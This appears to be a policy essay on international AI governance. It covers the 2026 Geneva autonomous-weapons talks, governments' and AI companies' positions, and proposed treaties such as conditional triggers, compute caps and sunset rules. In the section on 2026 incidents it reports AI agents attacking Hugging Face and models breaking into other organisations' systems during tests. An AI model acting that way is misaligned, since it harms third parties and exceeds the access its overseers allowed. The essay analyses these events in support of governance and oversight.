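The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a dispute over observers. Russia objected to the presence of the European Union and several campaign groups, so delegates again had to meet informally (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). By midweek, Stop Killer Robots' own count of states supporting a legally binding instrument had reached 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On Thursday, Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons (HeadTopics, *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*). The Red Cross wanted negotiations to take one year, while the United States proposed five. France tried to win support for a mixture of binding and non-binding rules.

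At the conference that ended on 21 November, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The conference instead told government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The experts will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that states had missed the chance to start negotiating one immediately.

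Like Russia, the United States resisted a binding treaty, but reports differ on how much it obstructed the talks. Løvold, who works for a fund that supports campaigns for such treaties, blames both countries in his headline. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, which also lists both as opponents of binding rules. But diplomats told The Guardian that only Russia had acted in bad faith and that American delegates had looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. Russia therefore seems to have blocked the mandate to negotiate, while the United States would probably have resisted binding rules later.

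Antena 3 first counts European states among those open to a new protocol, but then says that Britain, France and Germany opposed a binding law. France may appear in both groups because its proposal was partly binding.

### Scientific disagreement or military interest?

Scientists disagree about autonomous weapons. Some expect software to tell soldiers from civilians better than a frightened or tired person could. Others doubt that it will work reliably in the confusion of battle, and the Red Cross warns that such weapons can be unpredictable. If this disagreement were holding up the treaty, its opponents would probably ask for more evidence.

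In Geneva, Russia fought over observers, unrelated passages and one word. Other governments made the legal argument that the existing laws of war were enough. Military interest explains this behaviour better than scientific disagreement does. Russia and the United States both develop AI weapons, and the Los Angeles Times reported that both want fewer restrictions on that work.

Countries with a strong military interest in autonomous weapons do not always resist limits on them. China and Ukraine both have such an interest, yet both supported a new protocol or were open to one. China may have had little to lose. In a 2022 paper, it defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once launched to qualify, and few armies would want such a weapon. Ukraine's position is harder to explain, because drones matter a great deal in the war it is fighting.

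Governments may also doubt that they could detect violations. A drone that waits for a person's approval before firing can look identical to one that doesn't, and an army could turn the first into the second by changing its software. A similar problem kept underground nuclear tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty. But this doubt does not fully explain why Russia would not accept a mandate to negotiate, since a government worried about detection could still negotiate over inspections.

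The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons makes decisions by consensus, which makes resistance by a few states much more powerful. If each of its 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 28%. Supporters can negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty.

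### Governments that lead in AI and governments that don't

President Trump opposes international limits on AI mainly because he wants the United States to stay ahead. In September 2026 he gave this as his reason for being reluctant to add guardrails, according to The Straits Times. At the UN that month he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026).

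The American government also opposes the UN's effort to establish what scientists agree on about AI. In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay were the only countries to vote against appointing the 40 members of the UN's AI panel. American diplomats objected that the panel exceeded the UN's authority. By contrast, the United States still took part in the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, when American senators rejected the terms of the future Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The AI panel will have a harder time influencing a government that does not accept its role.

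China's interest in a treaty depends on how it sets the limit. Suppose the United States has 10 units of computing power for training AI and China has 4. Freezing both at their current levels would keep China behind, while capping both at 10 would let it catch up. Each government could therefore sincerely support a limit and still reject the other's version. They would also have to agree on how to count computing power that a country rents abroad. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

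China says it supports international governance. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly headquartered in Shanghai. But it did not sign the main statement that other governments issued in September 2026.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched that statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, although some reports counted 22 countries. They asked for mandatory tests before companies deploy frontier models and for shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help verify them and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared the proposed institution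 to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders' statement is not binding and doesn't specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were more willing to acknowledge the danger than to endorse a response. None of them was among the statement's first signatories, though all four had signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but didn't propose an institution.

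Most of the countries that signed the 2026 statement have no leading AI developer. In Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's terms they are natural "pushers", because an AI disaster could hurt them but a cap would cost them little. They do worry about losing access to the technology, and they signed a call for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. Developing countries had a similar fear that climate limits would keep them poor.

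The European Union has another reason to want international rules. The AI Act already imposes duties on developers who sell in Europe, and European firms will find these duties easier to bear if their competitors have similar ones everywhere. American CFC producers were in much the same position in 1986. In May, the Council of Europe (2026) also announced that the Union was the first to ratify its convention.

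Some campaigners think a treaty should not come first. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, objected that a treaty would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants governments to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Aguirre wants every country to license AI developers and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. If enough large markets did this, developers everywhere would have a reason to comply, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave countries a reason to join.

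### Companies that warn about their own products

Some AI developers warn that their technology is dangerous, whereas cigarette makers and most CFC producers began by disputing that their products were. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, while Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called this nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). Each man's position suits his company to some extent, since Anthropic presents itself as a careful developer and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if a treaty capped the computing power used for training.

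In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers and global cooperation, but committed Anthropic only to admitting evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for a slowdown and promised to admit evaluators. Employees made their own case in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Later that month, Amodei, Altman and the head of Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, none of which would necessarily stop a developer from building the most powerful system it can.

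OpenAI's position has also changed. In 2023 Altman suggested that the US government license powerful models, and his company proposed an international agency for superintelligence. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. Meta has been more consistently opposed to regulation. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic accepted.

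The American government has relied on a voluntary agreement between the White House and AI companies. That agreement can't bind companies abroad, so it doesn't solve the problem Trump and the AI companies mention most often, which is foreign competition.

Investors and executives have also spent heavily on American elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports light federal rules in place of state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into funds of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. These sums are far larger than the Global Climate Coalition's budget. But the money was aimed at American law, and nobody has shown how it affected the government's view of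 a treaty. It could matter indirectly, because senators who oppose regulating AI at home are unlikely to vote for a treaty that requires it.

### Are the warnings meant to burden rivals?

Critics suspect that AI developers warn of catastrophe to win rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In October 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused large companies of spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. A company with billions in revenue could easily pay $50 million for a licence, but that cost would put most start-ups out of business.

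The accusation can't explain why scientists outside these companies give the same warnings. Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. In 2024, Bengio, Hinton and two colleagues supported a California bill on powerful models. Opponents raised a related objection, that the bill would hurt small developers. The four pointed out that it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

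Large companies' behaviour over that bill also counts against Ng's theory. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although it would have spared most of their smaller rivals. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. California's governor vetoed it. A company that wanted to burden its competitors might still have preferred a different bill, so the episode doesn't rule out that motive for every developer.

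Developers that ask for a cap on AI capability are harder to suspect of self-interest than those that ask for expensive licences. Such licences favour large developers, while a cap restricts the leading developers first and gives others time to catch up.

AI developers could support a treaty for selfish reasons without harming its chances. American CFC producers supported international limits in 1986 partly to bind their European rivals, and their support helped. If AI developers want to burden their foreign rivals, they would have reason to welcome a treaty that covers China.

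### What could replace frontier AI

CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and the company began to support limits on them when it could sell substitutes. Among AI companies, dependence on frontier AI does not predict a company's position on regulation very well. OpenAI and Anthropic earn almost all their money from frontier AI, so a strict limit would threaten their whole business. Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising and would have less to lose, but Meta is among the strongest opponents of regulation.

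A substitute for frontier AI would have to do most of what customers want from it without the same danger. Specialised systems might be enough for some jobs, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Aguirre argues that controllable AI tools could drive scientific discovery and cure diseases. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, is trying to build an AI that answers questions and estimates risks but has no goals of its own. But many businesses now pay for agents that finish a task without supervision, and a system that only gives advice would not replace those agents.

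Developers might not need a new product under a cap, because they could keep selling the models they already have. Suppose two equal developers each spend $20 billion a year on building better models. If better models only take customers from the other developer, neither gains anything, and a cap saves each of them $20 billion a year. If better models also bring each developer $30 billion a year in new business, a cap costs each of them $10 billion a year. Investors who pay for ever larger data centres presumably expect the second outcome. DuPont, by contrast, could expect to earn more with a limit than without one.

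AI developers also have less reason than DuPont did to expect limits soon, since the current American government opposes international limits on AI. They can't count on a treaty to restrain their competitors either, because nobody has drafted trade rules or inspections that all the leading countries accept.

A military advantage is even harder to replace. A government that thinks AI will decide future wars won't give up that advantage for a safer product that is less effective in combat. It might accept a limit if its rivals accept the same one and it can check that they comply.

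### Did the 2026 incidents change anyone's position?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. These incidents were sudden and became public within weeks of one another, which makes them good candidates for a focusing event. They were less visible than the ozone hole, though, because newspapers had no satellite map to print.

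AI incidents clearly influenced what some governments said. The 22 leaders who signed the call in September referred to AI systems gaining unauthorised access before they mentioned any warnings. On the same day, the UN's scientific panel said that safeguards were "unravelling", and Aguirre's organisation linked this to the attack on Hugging Face. The United States and China set up their channel specifically for incidents, two months after the attack. Altman opposed government approval of new models in 2025, and in September 2026 he called for a slowdown but did not ask for government approval.

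It is hard to tell whether the leaders acted because of the incidents or the warnings that followed. On 8 September, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the company, put the chance above 10%. Days later, several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Støre said he had acted because representatives of AI companies had expressed concerns. The leaders acted two months after the first incident but less than two weeks after Coxon's warning, so the warnings may have been the more immediate cause. But fewer people might have believed the warnings if the incidents had not happened.

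No government that had resisted binding limits is known to have accepted any. Trump still rejected international governance, and Russia and the United States still opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. The Dutch Treaty Database lists no new signatures or ratifications of the Council of Europe's AI convention between June and late October. Even the governments that wanted more oversight asked only to explore creating an institution.

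Five months is a short time to judge the effect. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the first report of the ozone hole, and 28 months after July 2026 is November 2028. But governments had already decided to negotiate on CFCs when they learned of the hole, so the discovery could influence talks that were about to begin. The AI incidents would first have to lead governments to open talks.

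## Treaties that could be adopted before scientists agree

If governments opened talks on AI soon, they would negotiate while researchers still disagreed about whether people could lose control of it. Waiting for them to agree might take too long. The UN (2026) reported in July that its scientific panel warns clear evidence may come too late to be useful, and that the panel's first comprehensive report is not due until 2027. UN India's *AI explained* reports that the panel thinks governments can still establish effective global rules but may not be able to for long.

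The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments wait for conclusive data, people may suffer serious harm, but if governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work.

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described a more general dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that when cars were new, a British royal commission thought their worst problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time smog and traffic deaths were obvious, people had built cities around cars.

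AI may become hard to control much faster than cars did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above its proposed limit. Developers have released many such models for anyone to download, so no government can now stop people from using them.

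Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. In a treaty, the rules for changing or ending a limit therefore matter as much as the limit itself.

### When an early limit is worth its cost

Suppose governments will find out in two years whether a hazard is real. Limiting the activity until then causes a loss of 4 units either way. Waiting causes no loss if the hazard isn't real and a loss of 100 units if it is. If the hazard is real with probability p, the expected loss from waiting is 100p, so limiting the activity has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 4%.

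Suppose adopting a limit causes a loss of 4 units, while waiting risks a loss of 100. An expert who puts the probability of the larger loss at 5% expects to lose 5 units by waiting, and one who puts it at 50% expects to lose 50. Both should support the limit, even though their estimates differ tenfold. An expert who puts the probability at 1% expects to lose only 1 unit by waiting and should oppose the limit. Governments therefore don't need their experts to agree on a probability, as long as all the estimates are on the same side of 4%.

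The AI Impacts survey's median answer of 10% is an estimate of the chance that AI would *ever* cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. The decision depends on the chance that waiting these particular two years will make the difference, so the survey doesn't settle it. An expert who gives a 10% chance of disaster, but thinks only a tenth of that chance depends on the next two years, puts the relevant chance at 1% and should favor waiting. Forecasts of when AI will become dangerous therefore still matter, even if governments don't need a precise date.

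The example also assumes that the limit works. If it has only a 50% chance of preventing the harm, the break-even probability doubles to 8%, and the expert who puts the probability of harm at 5% should oppose the limit instead of supporting it.

The calculation also assumes that governments lift the limit if the hazard proves unreal. Suppose they instead keep it for twenty years at a cost of 2 a year. The limit then costs 40 if the hazard is unreal and still 4 if it is real, which raises the break-even probability to about 29%.

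Everyone in the example also agrees on the costs, which is unlikely. Someone who thinks the two-year limit would cost 20, because it would delay new medicines, would support it only if the probability were at least 20%. Someone who thinks waiting could cost 1,000 would need only 0.4%. Two experts who agree on the probability could therefore still disagree about the limit.

Finally, the example assumes that governments learn the answer in two years with or without the limit. If researchers must build advanced systems to find out whether they are dangerous, a limit could also delay the answer. But researchers might not agree in two years even without a limit. Radiation biologists, for example, have argued for decades about the effects of small doses.

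### The case for waiting for evidence

Yann LeCun has compared the debate about extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920", as TIME reported. An engineer in 1920 couldn't have known which parts of a jet engine would fail, so safety rules written then would probably have covered the wrong parts. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection when he vetoed the state's AI bill in 2024. He said the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it wasn't based on empirical analysis.

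The history of ozone research offers some support for waiting. A 1971 treaty banning supersonic aircraft to protect the ozone layer would have lost its scientific justification by 1978, when one calculation found that the aircraft would increase ozone. But the chemistry behind that calculation also turned out to be wrong, so lifting the ban because of it would have been a mistake too.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue against demanding a high standard of proof before regulating AI. They accept that good policy needs evidence but argue that the available evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers. Researchers can more easily document harms that are simple to measure or have happened before. AI companies also fund much of the research and control access to their systems. Casper and his co-authors note that tobacco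 and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

These historical examples are selective, because both hazards turned out to be real. Demands for more evidence would look more reasonable in a list that also included false alarms. But the three authors' main recommendation doesn't depend on these examples. They want governments to start by requiring developers to produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules, including model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reports. These rules would cost much less than a cap, and people who want to wait for evidence have good reason to support them. However, a developer could follow all of them and still build a dangerous system, so the rules might shorten the wait for evidence but would not limit AI in the meantime.

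### A framework convention with later protocols

Governments that agree on very little can still adopt a framework convention. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties, including one by the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas. Villalobos and Maas worry that a separate treaty for each AI problem would produce a patchwork of conflicting rules. Under a single framework, governments could accept precise duties where they have the political will and the technical knowledge, and vaguer ones elsewhere.

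Under such a convention, the parties would decide at their meetings when to negotiate limits, and nobody would have to declare that a trigger had been reached. Until then, complying might involve little more than submitting reports, which other governments and a secretariat could check. To sign, governments would only have to believe that AI might be dangerous enough to study together, which is a much weaker condition than scientific agreement that AI is hazardous.

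Critics of framework treaties can point out that they let governments postpone limits while appearing to act. Limits came two and a half years after the ozone framework and more than five years after the climate framework. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons still has no protocol on autonomous weapons, twelve years after talks on them began.

To reduce this delay, Villalobos and Maas recommend that the framework list the planned protocols and set a timetable for negotiating them. They also recommend deciding at the start how to verify compliance and which institution would do it. Governments met the deadlines they set for the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, but they may have set those deadlines because they were already willing to accept limits. A timetable might therefore not speed up reluctant governments.

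### A treaty that takes effect at a trigger

Governments could instead agree now on limits that would apply only if AI became dangerous enough. Bengio, Hinton and others recommended "if-then commitments", promises to act if AI systems showed certain dangerous abilities. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, then proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME in November 2024. Under the treaty, a group of countries including at least the United States and China would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control.

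Developers could still build AI for a single task, such as finding new medicines. They could also build more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year. The nonprofit describes this as the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite a less strict American goal, which is to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 0.01% a year. Any such limit would require someone to calculate the risk. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for the ways people might lose control of AI.

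Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom belong to the nonprofit, proposed a more detailed version in 2025. AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, would set a threshold of computing power. Developers would have to submit any model above it for testing at several points during its development, and the institutes would examine the model's inner workings as well as its answers. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause.

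To check compliance, governments would require cloud computing companies to identify their customers and report how much computing power each used. Governments could also use satellite images, records of energy use, customs data and inspections to look for hidden data centres. Accredited private auditors would review each developer's security and management.

Scientists could still disagree beforehand about whether a loss of control is likely, but they would need tests that show when it is close, and no such tests exist. The British institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. The evaluations cannot easily prove that a system is dangerous either. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, points out that a model that can answer questions about biology cannot necessarily help a novice make a weapon. He suggests more convincing tests, such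 as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with AI's help.

The 2025 proposal is unclear about what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but governments must pause its development only if the institutes determine that it does. While tests are immature, an institute may often be unable to show either. The treaty will rarely stop anyone if developers may continue in such cases, and will work much like an immediate cap on all models above the threshold if they must pause.

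The institutes may also lack independence. The nonprofit argues that they are independent of most developers because they are public, but being public also makes them dependent on governments. In 2025 the US government removed the word "safety" from its institute's name. For security reasons, each institute may be able to fully test only the models developed in its own country. An American body would then decide whether American companies had to stop, and China would have to trust its decision.

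A developer's system could also pass the trigger before anyone tested it. The nonprofit itself warns that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, could allow a company to build human-level AI in a few months of training. Scholefield and colleagues would reduce this risk by testing systems during development as well as at the end. Governments could set the trigger well below the suspected danger point, but that would stop more safe systems. They would also need to decide who settles disputes, since METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached one of its own thresholds.

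### An immediate cap on computing power

An immediate cap applies as soon as the treaty enters into force, so nobody has to declare a trigger. Miotti published an early draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). In November 2025, Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a far more detailed draft aimed at preventing superintelligence. Both drafts measure computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

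| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Supervision of training | From 10²¹ FLOP | From 10²² FLOP |
| Models already above the cap | States must forbid people to own or use them | People may keep using them, but may not add more than 10²³ FLOP of training |
| Who can change the cap | States at a yearly review, and later a new agency | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
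| Checks on compliance | States report their own hardware and negotiate terms for outside investigators | Register of chips, monitored data centres, inspections and intelligence |
| Grounds for lifting the cap | Compelling evidence that the agency can build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely | Possibly a consensus that safety methods work, a record of success over years, and controls on misuse |

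Neither draft bases its cap on a known danger point. Scher and colleagues say they chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. Their cap is about a third of the computation that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. In other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the threshold for international rules varies by a factor of ten thousand, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

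Governments could adopt such a cap without agreeing on where the danger begins. They would need to accept that more computing power generally makes AI more capable, which researchers have observed many times, and that the danger is likely enough to justify the cap. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of human extinction is more than enough. They add that people who doubt that AI could escape human control might support a halt for other reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment or war.

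Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed cap would delay useful AI, hurt the industry and give up the American lead. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. But if a more capable general system would have found a cure sooner, some patients who could have been saved would die. Supporters of a cap can reasonably argue that the danger from AI outweighs such losses, but they must count them as permanent losses rather than delays.

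Another objection is that governments could abuse the power to monitor data centres and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This argument is strong only for someone who already expects superintelligence fairly soon.

### Counting chips and watching researchers

Governments would start enforcing the 2025 draft by controlling AI chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of these expensive, specialised chips and only a few companies make them. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it to a declared site.

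Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. Anyone trying to cheat would therefore have to link many small clusters together, which the draft forbids. The draft also requires governments to make reasonable efforts to track chip sales. For any training between the two thresholds, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve it in writing.

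A serious weakness of the draft is that either the United States or China could block a surprise inspection of its own sites. These inspections need the consent of every member of an executive council, which would initially consist of those two countries. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but stopping one under that treaty takes a three-quarters vote of its council. Their draft makes up for this only partly, by protecting whistleblowers and letting both countries use their own intelligence agencies.

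Better training methods are an even harder problem because they have cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Advances could also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the necessary computing power about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately, but only for thirty days unless the council approved.

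Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some AI research. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, so governments could probably notice a large secret project. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a new method with ordinary computers might escape attention. The 1963 test ban avoided this problem by covering only the tests that governments could detect. A treaty that capped only large clusters of chips would likewise be easier to enforce, but it would lose its effect as methods improved.

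### Agreeing in advance on how limits end

A government may refuse a cap if it fears the cap will outlast the danger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined nine earlier treaties on arms, ozone and climate and found that none set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most instead had rules for countries that wanted to leave early.

Past arms treaties give little reason to fear that states will be trapped in an agreement. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Arms limits may be more likely to end too early than too late. But AI treaties could create groups with an interest in keeping them, such as companies that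 a cap on AI protects from new competitors.

Finke compares several ways of deciding when to relax a cap on computing power. A fixed term is easy to verify and has many precedents, but the cap would expire whether or not the danger had passed. Developers who expected it to expire could also spend its last years preparing to scale up quickly afterward. Governments could instead wait for a period without AI accidents, but the systems the cap permits might be harmless even if those it forbids would be dangerous. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an accident deliberately.

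Governments could also ask a council of experts whether it is safe to relax the cap. This would again require scientists to agree, this time before limits could end. The council might estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the treaty, but a government that was more or less cautious than the experts could reject their answer.

A narrower question might be easier to settle, such as whether an AI system can resist attempts to make it give harmful answers, but even then early results can mislead. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to get an AI system to give harmful answers to ten test questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the challenge opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Governments that had relaxed their limits because of the first result would have done so too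 soon.

Finke suggests adopting the cap first and the conditions for relaxing it later, because nobody yet knows which conditions to set. This reverses the order of the Vienna Convention, which left the limits for later. He wants the limits first because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. If governments could not agree on them by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

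Members could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the treaty began building one, a member could leave in time to stay ahead. He assumes members have no technical means of shutting down one another's systems, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

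A fixed term would make an early limit easier to justify. In the earlier example, a limit that cost 2 a year and would last twenty years if it proved unnecessary was worthwhile only if the probability of a real hazard was above 29%. If the limit ended after five years, that threshold would fall to about 9%. But Scher and colleagues doubt that five years would be long enough to make superintelligence safe, and want a treaty that could last for decades.

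If researchers still disagree when governments must decide whether to keep a cap, the treaty's rule for a deadlock will determine whether it continues. Under Finke's terms the cap ends unless governments agree to extend it, so a government that wants to resume training can refuse. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the cap stays at its existing level unless the council approves a change, so either the United States or China can keep it in place. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol's deepest cut in CFCs would go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop it. A government that is unsure about the danger will probably find it easier to sign a treaty that expires, but such a treaty gives the least protection if the danger is real and scientists are slow to agree.
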